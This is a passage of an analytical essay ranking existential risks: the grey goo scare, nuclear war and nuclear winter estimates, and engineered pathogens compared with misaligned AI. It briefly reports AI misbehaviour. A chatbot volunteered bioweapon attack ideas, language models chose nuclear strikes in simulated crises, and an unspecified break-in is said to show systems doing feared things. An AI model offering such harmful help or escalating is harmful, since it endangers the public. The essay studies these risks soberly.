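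Others were divided. A writer in The New Atlantis (2004) thought nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. In a letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but of none who would endorse his claim about water. But *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), from Britain's Royal Society, reports that many participants at a workshop the Society ran with the Royal Academy of Engineering thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some were more concerned about whether loose nanoparticles might damage people's health.

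The two academies kept that emphasis in their full report of July 2004. Newspapers had been running headlines about grey goo after remarks by the Prince of Wales. A member of the academies' working group, writing in Physics World, called the report "a welcome dose of common sense". That August, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) described the idea of planet-eating machines as "probably wide of the mark".

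By then Drexler had dropped the scenario himself. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that factories that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient than swarms of replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) concluded that nobody had a reason to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator would require. He wished he had described the technology from the start as a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer. He thought the real danger was what people would choose to do with such machines while their countries competed for wealth and power.

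None of this had much visible effect on the conference in Oxford four years later, where the median participant still gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction. Phoenix and Drexler had removed a reason to fear accidents, but their argument did not rule out weapons. It probably mattered more in the end that the technology did not arrive. Joy's 20 years ended in 2020, and nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described in 1986. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s, a decade that has a little over three years left.

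### Unbuilt does not mean impossible

Scientists sometimes show that a feared disaster cannot happen. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy recounts that a revised calculation cut the chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and that Teller later ruled the danger out entirely. Physicists could do this because the question was about matter and energy, which they understood well.

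Nobody showed that grey goo was physically impossible. The press release for Phoenix and Drexler's paper, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still described runaway replicators as possible under the laws of physics, though not with the tools of the time. Bacteria already copy themselves at that scale, so Smalley could argue only against mechanical replicators. Grey goo dropped down the list of feared risks because the machines looked hard to build, their inventor found a better design, and decades passed without anyone building them.

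The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that the fear was exaggerated. The people surveyed in 2008 were estimating the risk up to 2100, and only 18 of those 92 years have passed. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over the whole period, about 1 percentage point of it would fall before today, so someone with a correct estimate would have been 99% confident of seeing no such disaster by now. If most of the danger lay late in the century, the absence of a disaster is even weaker evidence. The slow progress of the technology is a much better reason to lower the estimate, since the machines that people might misuse do not exist.

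### What grey goo suggests about AI

A sceptic could turn this history into an argument about AI:

1. In 2008, people who studied catastrophic risk thought that nanotechnology weapons and AI were equally likely to cause extinction.
2. They were badly wrong about nanotechnology.
3. They reached both estimates in much the same way.
4. They were therefore probably badly wrong about AI too.

The second premise is plausible but too strong, because a 5% forecast allows for a 95% chance that nothing happens. The third has good support. The same people estimated both risks on the same form, and each time they had to imagine a machine nobody had made and guess whether anyone could control it. Drexler warned in 1986 that replicating assemblers and thinking machines both threatened life on Earth. In 2003 he argued, much as some AI developers do now, that a country that held back from nanotechnology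 would be disarming itself while its rivals pressed ahead.

So the 2008 estimate for AI deserves little weight. Today's estimates may deserve more, because people have learned far more about AI since then than about assemblers. AI companies sell working systems, and evaluators can test each new model against the last, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Astra. If progress stalled, outsiders would have a good chance of noticing. Investors are also spending enormous sums to make the systems more capable, whereas the kind of nanotechnology Drexler described never attracted comparable investment.

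A sceptic can give a good answer to part of this, which is that nanotechnology also had products and public funding. The United States set up a National Nanotechnology Initiative, and companies sold stain-resistant trousers as nanotechnology, but neither brought assemblers much closer. Drexler complained that the word had come to cover a range of almost unrelated research. Perhaps chatbots have likewise not brought superintelligence much closer.

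The comparison fails at one important point, because nanotechnology products never copied themselves, even badly, whereas current AI systems already do some of what people fear in a weaker form, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The sceptic's comparison still has some force on the later step, which is whether such systems could overcome everyone who tried to stop them.

Incentives also differ. Phoenix and Drexler could dismiss runaway replicators partly because a desktop factory is better at making things. But people worry about AI's ability to act for long periods without supervision, and customers will pay for that ability.

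Joy's essay offers a useful test of this because it also makes a forecast about machine intelligence. He thought that advances in computing might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. It is too early to judge that forecast, and he may yet be wrong, but it already looks much better than his forecast about assemblers. He based the robot forecast on decades of measured growth in computing power, and the assembler forecast on one encouraging conversation and a related advance in electronics. He wrote both in the same alarmed mood, but was more reliable where he had a trend to work from.

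### The atomic bomb as the opposite case

Anyone who dismisses the risk from AI because of grey goo has to explain why the same reasoning would not have dismissed the atomic bomb. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, called the idea of drawing power from atoms "moonshine". Within days Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks apart releases neutrons that break apart others, but he did not know of any element that would behave this way. A few experts had an argument with no precedent, and Rutherford thought it was nonsense, as Smalley later thought about assemblers.

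At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium. A few months later, experimenters in Paris and New York found that the splitting released spare neutrons. By Szilard's later account, Enrico Fermi still put the chance of a chain reaction at only about 10%. Fermi's team achieved one in December 1942, in the first reactor, which they built in Chicago. Less than three years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

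Defenders of AI's high ranking can't simply cite the atomic bomb as a precedent, because Drexler did so too. His open letter compared his studies of assemblers to the calculations about chain reactions that physicists made before the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. People can cite Szilard to support a worry about an unbuilt machine, or grey goo to dismiss it. The bomb project itself produced both a justified alarm and a false one, since the physicists were right about the weapon but wrong to fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

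A fair test of past alarms would start with a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, and Bostrom's 2002 list comes close. None of its disasters has happened, but he did not predict that any would happen by now. The technologies behind them have progressed unevenly. Nuclear weapons already existed in 2002. Genetic engineering and AI have advanced a great deal since then, but assemblers have not. On that evidence, people who worry about future technology have picked some that arrived and at least one that hasn't. This record is too small and mixed to give a rate of false alarms.

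The cases differ in how many of their missing steps have been filled in. For the bomb, experimenters supplied them within a decade. For assemblers, nobody has shown in the 40 years since Drexler's book that a machine can reliably build a wide range of products by pushing molecules together. AI falls somewhere between the two. Researchers have built systems that can plan and act without help, but none that could defeat a determined human response.

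Halving the 2008 estimate for AI because grey goo, one of the two leading fears, came to nothing would still leave AI at 2.5%, above engineered pandemics at 2% and nuclear war at 1%. To bring AI level with nuclear war, a reader would have to divide the estimate by five, or by a hundred on Ord's figures. One failed alarm cannot justify a correction that large. AI could still drop off the list as grey goo did, if progress stopped well short of the systems people fear, or if developers found that tools that never act on their own were cheaper and better at the same work.

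## The case for ranking nuclear war above AI

People who answered the 2008 survey in Oxford thought nuclear war was twice as likely as superintelligent AI to kill a billion people before 2100, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Nuclear specialists who worry more about their own field than about AI are usually thinking of a billion deaths rather than extinction. They argue that nuclear war is a greater danger than AI, and also that AI is dangerous mainly because it makes nuclear war more likely. These claims are easy to confuse, but a person can believe the second without having any view about which danger is worse.

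### What nuclear specialists say about the order

Ted Nordhaus and Mark Lynas wrote in *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025) that "no other risk to human societies remotely rivals nuclear warfare". This was after India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire in May 2025. Nordhaus directs the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, and Lynas has written a book about nuclear war. They were mainly comparing nuclear war with climate change, so the remark is weak evidence for ranking nuclear war above AI.

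Alexandra Bell heads the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that scientists founded in 1945 because they feared the bomb. In Truthout's *threat of nuclear war is rising*, she said that "if we get the nuclear problem wrong, nothing else matters". That is a good reason to work on nuclear war, but not to rank it above AI, because someone who fears extinction from AI could say the same. Bell's predecessor came closer to a ranking in 2024, when she said of AI that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential", according to Shapira in *doomsday clock*. The "yet" made that judgment provisional, and AI systems have advanced a great deal in the two years since.

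The Bulletin also sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 its experts moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, partly because they think the nuclear danger is extreme. But the clock also covers climate change and AI, so it can't be used to rank the three risks. It doesn't measure probability either, and it stood at 12 minutes after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. John Mecklin, the magazine's long-serving editor, acknowledged in Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* that the clock is a metaphor and reflects the judgement of about 18 experts, not a scientific calculation.

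In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on global threats to health named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as the only two of its 17 threats that could cause extinction this century. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), the Commission took its odds from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters in that tournament estimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.07%, and specialists estimated it at 0.55%. Both groups' estimates for AI were well above these, so the Commission's odds do not support ranking nuclear war above AI as an extinction risk.

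Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, does not rank AI and nuclear war against each other. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls disarming AI and preventing nuclear war "two existential challenges" and argues that governments can no longer deal with them separately. More than a dozen Nobel laureates took a similar position in July, when they signed a declaration in Rome on both technologies, as Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace*. The laureates and other experts want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations, according to Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

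### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

The second claim has more support among nuclear specialists, and it does not require AI to have goals of its own. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems could start a nuclear war by accident. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin studies cybersecurity and nuclear policy at Stanford. They worry that AI could worsen leaders' blind spots, make threats escalate faster, and overwhelm people with information during a crisis.

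Kimball describes three ways this might happen. An AI system might give a commander a short list of military responses and leave out diplomatic options. AI systems also often sound confident when they are wrong, and a leader under stress might trust the machine's analysis over their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Or autonomous weapons might attack a site linked to a country's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear reply. Kimball says India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not reply with nuclear weapons, so such attacks do not always lead to nuclear war.

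AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) rejects the scenario in which a machine decides to launch. Researchers at King's College London had found that language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but the commentary argues that no leader would let a model make that decision. It reasons that politicians do not hand over their most important choices, that China reserves the power to launch for one man, and that American law calls for a person to stay involved. Researchers who examined more than 9,000 published requests from the Chinese military for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions. RAND's finding that current safeguards are enough fits this view, though its researchers added, according to the Los Angeles Times, that this could change if AI entered the chain of decision.

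Even so, according to the same commentary, AI will probably make war more likely, partly by giving leaders less time to think. They have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of attack and decide what to do. New gliding missiles, which AI helps steer around sensors and defences, could cut that to less than ten minutes. AI also makes it harder for each side to judge the other's strength. Analysts can count ships and warheads, but they have no good way to measure how a rival's AI would perform in battle. This could lead them to overestimate the enemy, a mistake that has driven arms races before.

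These arguments are plausible, but none is quantified. They also do not support the first claim, because if AI makes nuclear war more likely, the case for worrying about AI becomes stronger too.

A third argument is about the form an AI disaster might take, and it is compatible with any ranking of the risks. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to the 2023 extinction statement because it invited people to imagine AI as a sudden blast. They think AI more closely resembles nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Most of the harm would come later, as one system after another failed, and the winter might kill far more people than the explosions. They see early signs of such failures in the way AI spreads disinformation and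 distrust.

### The yearly chance of nuclear war

Comparing the two dangers requires an estimate of how often nuclear wars happen, but nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945. In 2008, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman broke the problem into steps. He counted three events in 50 years, or 6% a year, that could have led to a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and one of the three did. He then guessed that such a crisis has a 10–50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this use has a 10–50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the low values (0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1) gives a 0.02% chance of full-scale war each year, and the high values give 0.5%.

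Hellman's range covers only one route to nuclear war. He later put the total risk at around 1% a year. He reasoned that 10% was too high because the world had gone decades without a nuclear war, and that 0.1% was too low because it would mean expecting deterrence to work for about a thousand years.

In a 2024 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5%, while a separate group of experienced forecasters said 1%. In January 2024, volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus collectively gave a 29% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050.

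A small yearly chance of nuclear war grows into a larger one over time. If the chance is p each year, the chance of avoiding war for a century is (1 − p) to the power of 100. At 1% a year, that is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one war is about 63%. The table converts all the estimates in the same way.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman 2008, low | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% | 2% |
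| Hellman 2008, high | Same | 0.5% | 39% |
| Hellman, later | Full-scale war | 1% | 63% |
| Experienced forecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 5% |
| Nuclear experts | Same | 0.24% | 22% |
| Metaculus | At least one detonation in war | 1.3% | 73% |

The estimates vary partly because they cover different events. A single detonation is much more likely than a war that kills 10 million people. Even for the same event, though, the experts' estimate is more than four times the forecasters'.

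The conversion also assumes that the yearly chance is constant and known. When the yearly chance is uncertain, compounding its average value overstates the risk over a century. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The average, 1.05%, compounds to 65%. But 0.1% compounds to about 10% and 2% to about 87%, so the chance of war over the century is about 48%.

Close calls are another way to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war. The Lancet Commission found records of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams. That is one close call every three years. If one in 33 of them led to war, the yearly chance would be about 1%, the same as Hellman's. But we can't tell from the record whether one in 33 is right, because we would expect 21 close calls without a war at that rate and also at a much lower one. Some of the close calls may have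 looked more dangerous afterwards than they were, and others may still be secret.

The table also gives a sense of how much AI might matter as a cause of war. If AI doubled the experts' yearly figure from 0.24% to 0.49%, even without launching any weapons itself, the chance over a century would rise from 22% to 39%.

### From the first explosion to famine

Whether a first nuclear strike becomes a catastrophe depends on escalation. Mecklin told Salon that in most war games the use of one or two small weapons escalates into full nuclear war. Metaculus forecasters were less pessimistic, estimating in February 2024 that if a nuclear weapon killed anyone before 2050, there was a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. Players in a war game lose nothing by escalating, so the forecasters may be nearer the truth, but they have no more experience of such a crisis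 than the players. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *nuclear winter why study it now* (2026) asks whether scientists should study limited exchanges at all, since nobody can promise that a nuclear war would stay limited.

A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires across many square kilometres. If the fires are fierce enough, they carry soot above the clouds into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise further, and winds spread it around the world. It can stay there for years while the ground below gets colder and drier.

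Alan Robock and colleagues calculated in 2007 that 5 million tonnes of soot would cool the Earth's surface by about 1.25°C on average, and 150 million tonnes by 7–8°C, which is more than the difference between today's climate and the last ice age. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) then used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve, assuming that countries would stop trading food.

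| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Fall in calories from crops | Killed directly | Dead from hunger within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last a war between the United States and Russia. India and Pakistan together have fewer than 400 warheads today, so the war in the middle row would require larger arsenals than they have. In every row, hunger kills many more people than the bombs do, and most of the victims live in countries that took no part in the war.

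Several well-known warnings appear to depend on these results, so they should not count as separate evidence. Editors of more than 100 medical journals warned that 250 weapons could kill 120 million people outright and put 2 billion at risk of famine, according to The Independent's *Nuclear catastrophe threat is 'great and growing'*. Both numbers closely match another of Xia's scenarios. Kemp, in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, cites recent estimates of more than 5 billion casualties from a full-scale war, which fits the last row.

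The weakest step is the estimate of how much soot a war would produce. A team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a regional war in 2018 and found that little soot would reach the stratosphere. Robock and others replied that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn, so no firestorm formed. The researcher Vasco Grilo put the two groups' results on the same scale and found that the Robock group's implied 68 times as much soot per kiloton as the Los Alamos team's. If the Los Alamos team is right, a regional war would still kill tens of millions of people but would cause no global famine.

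Xia's famine figures could also be too high or too low. The models leave out responses that could reduce famine, such as farmers planting hardier crops or turning pasture into fields, and governments sending food aid or no longer turning crops into fuel. They also leave out shortages of fertiliser and fuel, which would make harvests worse.

In 2025 the US National Academies published a report that traced the environmental effects of nuclear war from the explosions through to their impact on society. It found large uncertainties, particularly about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and called for better data and models. According to *Ending Nuclear Weapons, Before They End Us* (Abbasi, 2025), the United Nations has appointed its own panel of 21 scientists, whose final report is due in 2027. Until researchers settle the dispute about soot, a reasonable estimate of deaths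 in a large war ranges from tens of millions to several billion.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on schedule in February 2026. The Trump administration promised a new era of arms control with more countries, but Kimball writes that it has since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China. China has never joined a treaty limiting its arsenal, and it broke off arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

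Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) put the total at 12,241 warheads, more than 90% of them American or Russian, and reported that experts expected the number to rise. A newer count from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by Salon, is 12,187. These totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantling, so the lower count is not evidence of disarmament. A country can dismantle old weapons while it deploys new ones. The nine countries spent $119 billion on nuclear weapons last year, of which the United States spent $69 billion.

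The Arms Control Association says in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the risk of nuclear war is greater than at any time since the Cold War ended. Without New START's limits, the United States and Russia could build larger arsenals, which would make the worst possible war worse. Without limits or inspections, each side also has to guess what the other is building, which makes a mistake in a crisis more likely. Nobody has estimated how much this changes the yearly chance of war. The experts in the 2024 survey answered before the treaty lapsed, but they already knew when it would end.

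The arsenals are still much smaller than they were in the 1980s, when the world had about 70,000 warheads. Mecklin points out that American and Russian leaders withdrew thousands of weapons by agreement in 1991 and 1992, without long negotiations. The risk could fall quickly again, which is a reason to work on it.

### Grilo's estimate of extinction from nuclear war

Defenders of AI's ranking can accept almost everything above. They reply that nuclear war might kill billions of people but is very unlikely to kill everyone. In Xia's worst case, at least about a billion people survive. Australia's output of major crops and fish rises by 24% in the second year, because much of the country stays warm enough to grow wheat despite the cooling. Mecklin himself told Salon that a few people might live through a full-scale war, though he thought civilisation would be over.

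Grilo is a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he published his estimate in his own name. He worked in two stages and concluded that the chance of nuclear war causing human extinction is about 6 in a trillion per year between 2025 and 2050.

In the first stage, he multiplied three probabilities:

1. The chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war in a given year, which he took from Metaculus: 1.31%.
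2. The chance that the world then cannot grow enough food for everyone: 4.22%.
3. The chance that such a shortage leads to extinction: 1 in a million.

The result is 5.5 in 10 billion.

For the second step, he ran a million simulated wars that varied in the number of weapons, the share that hit cities, and the soot they produced. From Xia's results he calculated that the world would run short of food if about 84 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. Below that amount, there would be at least 1,910 calories a day for each person, provided people shared food equally, wasted none at home, and ate the crops they now feed to animals. He doubted that people would share food equally, but thought other adaptations would make up for it.

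In the second stage, he used the death tolls of past wars to estimate the chance that a war in any given year would kill everyone, which he put at about 6 in 100 trillion. He then took the geometric mean of this and the first stage's figure (the square root of their product), which gave 6 in a trillion.

Grilo's estimate comes to about 1 in 1.7 billion over a century, compared with Ord's 1 in 1,000 for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Grilo thinks Ord greatly overestimated the risk. He also concludes that donors who want to prevent extinction should fund work on AI rather than on nuclear war.

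### Objections to the estimate

The third probability has the least support. Grilo took it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a 1 in a million chance of extinction in an average year. But the chance should be higher in a year when the world cannot feed itself. Grilo notes that Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked with Robock on the 2007 study, guessed a risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for 150 million tonnes of soot. Grilo thought his own figure was compatible with this because his soot threshold is lower, but many of the wars above that threshold would produce much more soot than the minimum.

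The figure from past wars is also doubtful. None of those wars could block out the sun, so their death tolls may be a poor guide to one that could. Grilo's choice of average gives this figure more influence than it might seem to have. Someone who thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right should add them and divide by two, which gives 2.8 in 10 billion, almost 50 times his answer.

The table shows what happens to the risk when these assumptions change one after another.

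| Assumptions | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Grilo's own | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Without the figure from past wars | 1 in 18 million |
| Also raising the risk after a food shortage to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 180,000 |
| Also raising it to 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,800 |

The risk after a food shortage would have to be nearly 2% to reach Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000. That is 180 times Oman's higher guess, although Ord's estimate also covers a collapse that people survive but never recover from.

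Another objection is that no model of something so complicated can justify a number as small as 6 in a trillion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Grilo's model is badly wrong, and that in this case the true risk is 1 in a million a year. This possibility adds 1 in a billion, about 170 times his estimate. Grilo accepts that people should distrust very small probabilities but thinks they can take this too far. A model that gave a 1 in a trillion chance of a recession in 2009 would have been absurd because recessions are common, whereas no past war has come close to killing everyone. He also points out that unknown dangers affect AI as much as nuclear war. This is a fair reply to someone who adds a margin for the unknown only to the nuclear estimate, but it does not justify the precise figure.

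Grilo's comparison with AI has a similar weakness. He put the yearly risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 100,000, about 1.7 million times the nuclear figure. He used the lifespan of mammals in both estimates. The nuclear estimate started from the history of war, whereas for AI he applied the lifespan directly to an ordinary year, then raised the resulting risk tenfold on his own judgement. He justifies the AI estimate by arguing that species often die out when they meet a new competitor, which advanced AI might be. Readers who doubt this analogy have reason to doubt most of the gap, although they might still think AI is the greater extinction risk.

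A nuclear war might also ruin humanity's long-term future without causing extinction, by destroying governments, industry and knowledge so thoroughly that the survivors never rebuild. Grilo thinks recovery would be extremely likely. He cites an estimate that the largest first strike by any country could destroy an area about 70% the size of Portugal, or 3.4% of the world's urban land. The estimate is evidence against the idea that bombs could flatten every city, but it doesn't cover famine or the collapse of trade.

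His numbers make extinction look almost impossible, but they also give nuclear specialists a better argument than he may have intended. Multiplying only the first two probabilities gives a 0.055% yearly chance of a nuclear war that leaves the world short of food. If that rate held for a century, the chance of such a war, and with it the worst famine in history, would be about 5%.

### What would put nuclear war first

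On Ord's measure, nuclear war can rank above AI only if a war is likely enough and has a high enough chance of permanently ruining humanity's future. The table shows how high the chance of permanent ruin, given a war, would have to be for the nuclear risk to equal the AI risk. For the AI risk, it uses Ord's 10%, then the 3% and 0.38% chances of extinction from the 2022 tournament. The tournament's figures run only to 2100, so the comparison is rough.

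| Chance of nuclear war within 100 years | To match AI at 10% | To match AI at 3% | To match AI at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (Hellman) | 16% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 22% (nuclear experts) | 46% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 5% (experienced forecasters) | Impossible | 64% | 8% |

To rank nuclear war above AI, someone who accepts Ord's figure for AI and the nuclear experts' figure for war would have to believe that nearly half of all wars that kill 10 million people end humanity's prospects permanently. That is very hard to defend, because many such wars would be regional and leave most countries standing. Hellman's figure is for full-scale war, so the share it requires, 16%, is less far-fetched, but defending it still takes an argument that a billion or more survivors could not recover over thousands of years. Mecklin's remark that civilisation would be over is not such an argument, since he was talking about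 the way we live now.

In the last column, by contrast, someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.38% and agrees with Hellman about the chance of war would rank nuclear war above AI if they thought the survivors had even a 1 in 170 chance of never recovering. Nobody has good evidence that the chance is lower than that. So nuclear war can rank first even as a threat to humanity's whole future, but only for someone who already thinks the risk from AI is far smaller than Ord does.

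## The case that engineered pathogens deserve priority over misaligned AI

To rank nuclear war above AI on Ord's figures, someone has to close a hundredfold gap. For engineered pathogens the gap is only threefold, which is no larger than the error Ord allowed for in each number. The argument for putting pathogens first has four premises:

1. Pandemics have killed a large share of humanity before.
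2. People could design a pathogen worse than any natural one.
3. The number of people able to do so is growing.
4. Experts already know of defences that would work, but nobody has built them on the scale needed.

None of these premises is about AI, so they aren't enough to show that pathogens deserve priority over it. That conclusion also requires a premise that misaligned AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe, or that work on it would achieve less.

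### Who makes the case

Much of the argument comes from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) said that pandemic weapons could do more harm than nuclear weapons. He also said that trying to predict which viruses could cause a pandemic is the greatest security risk in the life sciences, because an attacker could use a list of them. His paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *Delay, Detect, Defend*, argues that pandemic agents are about as lethal as nuclear weapons and will be far easier to obtain. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that nature can already produce the kind of pathogen needed to kill billions and set civilisation back by at least a century. None of these claims compares the risk from pathogens with the risk from AI.

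The Cipher Brief asked Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whether a hundred other things worried him more than AI's effect on biology. He did not rank his worries. He called AI an "accelerant" of an older danger, the misuse of advanced science, and asked for tests and rules for new models.

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, is more alarmed. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic that year at 1–2%. But he was describing how AI makes pathogens more dangerous, and did not present engineered pathogens and misaligned AI as competing priorities.

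Esvelt and Inglesby were also among the 38 scientists who warned about bacteria built from mirror-image molecules in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The group asked that nobody create such organisms, but did not compare their risks with those of AI.

These specialists all want biological risks to get more attention, but none of them argues in these works that pathogens should come before misaligned AI. Some people in their field rank AI higher. A biosecurity worker who commented on a 2021 essay about survivors of a pandemic called AI "substantially more important" for humanity's long-term future. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* rates pandemics "somewhat less pressing" than AI, though it acknowledges that some people find the biological threat much more plausible because diseases have killed on a large scale before. Oren Etzioni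 does say that the virus worries him more, but he is a computer scientist.

### State programmes and laboratory leaks

The first premise is true of natural diseases. The Black Death killed about 10% of the world's population. Epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas probably played a major role in the loss of around 80% of Mexico's native population in the sixteenth century. The outbreaks that people have caused through weapons or research have been much smaller. These are some of the cases that 80,000 Hours lists:

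| Date | Event | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Japan's Unit 731 used anthrax, cholera and plague in China | Thousands dead, possibly many more |
| 1977 | A flu strain from 1950 reappeared, probably because of a faulty vaccine trial | Mostly young people fell ill |
| 1978 | Smallpox escaped from a British laboratory | 1 death |
| 1979 | A Soviet military laboratory released anthrax by accident | About 60 deaths |
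| 1984 | A religious group contaminated salad bars in Oregon | More than 750 infections |
| 2001 | Someone posted anthrax to American news outlets and senators | 5 deaths |

The 1977 flu, the closest thing to a precedent for a pandemic of human origin, spread around the world but was mild. Covid-19, whose origin is still disputed, has about seven million recorded deaths.

Governments were prepared to kill more people with biological weapons than the death tolls show. Moulange says the Soviet Union very likely produced smallpox in large quantities, and that its leaders meant to use it in a major war with the United States. The US State Department believes that Russia, Iran and North Korea have all pursued biological weapons in recent years. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the norm against biological weapons may be weakening, since Russia, North Korea and Syria have used banned chemical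 weapons without lasting consequences.

This history is good evidence that laboratories leak and that states will build terrible weapons in secret, but weaker evidence that anyone will use them. The Soviet programme ended without a deliberate release, as far as the public knows. Terrorists with the motive to use such weapons rarely have the skill. David Manheim, who studies extreme risks, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk* that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it.

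### Whether design can escape nature's limits

A virus that kills its hosts quickly gives them less time to infect others, so milder strains often spread further. Natural viruses therefore don't evolve to kill as many people as possible, but someone designing a weapon could aim directly for harm. Moulange rejects the saying that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist for this reason, and told 80,000 Hours that "we can do worse than nature."

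He accepts that lethality trades off against spread, but says the trade-off is "not 1:1", so a virus could be much deadlier and still spread easily. Some rabbit viruses kill more than 90% of the animals they infect. HIV also avoids the trade-off, because a person can carry and transmit it for a decade without symptoms.

There is also some evidence that designers can improve on nature. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, and Moulange says that some outperformed the best natural ones. But these viruses are among the simplest known and only had to infect bacteria in a laboratory. A pandemic virus would have to overcome human immune systems and spread through societies trying to stop it.

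The critical review of *The Precipice* doubts that designers could choose a pathogen's properties so freely, because improving one property often weakens another. It cites a well-known 2012 experiment in which a dangerous bird flu gained the ability to pass between ferrets through the air, but none of the ferrets that caught it that way died. The review also suggests that an extremely lethal pathogen would probably make people ill soon after infection, which would make them easier to isolate.

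The rabbit viruses give each side some support. Australia released one of them, myxoma, in 1950 to control its rabbits, and at first it killed almost every animal it infected. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced the original, and the rabbit population survived. A designer controls a pathogen's initial traits, but natural selection acts on it once it spreads. A fast pandemic could still kill enormous numbers of people before selection made much difference. Design could therefore plausibly produce a pathogen worse than the 1918 flu, which is all the second premise requires, but this doesn't show that it could produce one with no weaknesses.

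### How many people could do it

Esvelt has estimated that more than 1,000 people could assemble a virus once scientists had identified it as capable of causing a pandemic. Some fear that AI will make this number much larger. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot for an AI company and found that it suggested ideas for an attack that he had not asked about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Companies replied that such answers contain only public information and do not enable real harm.

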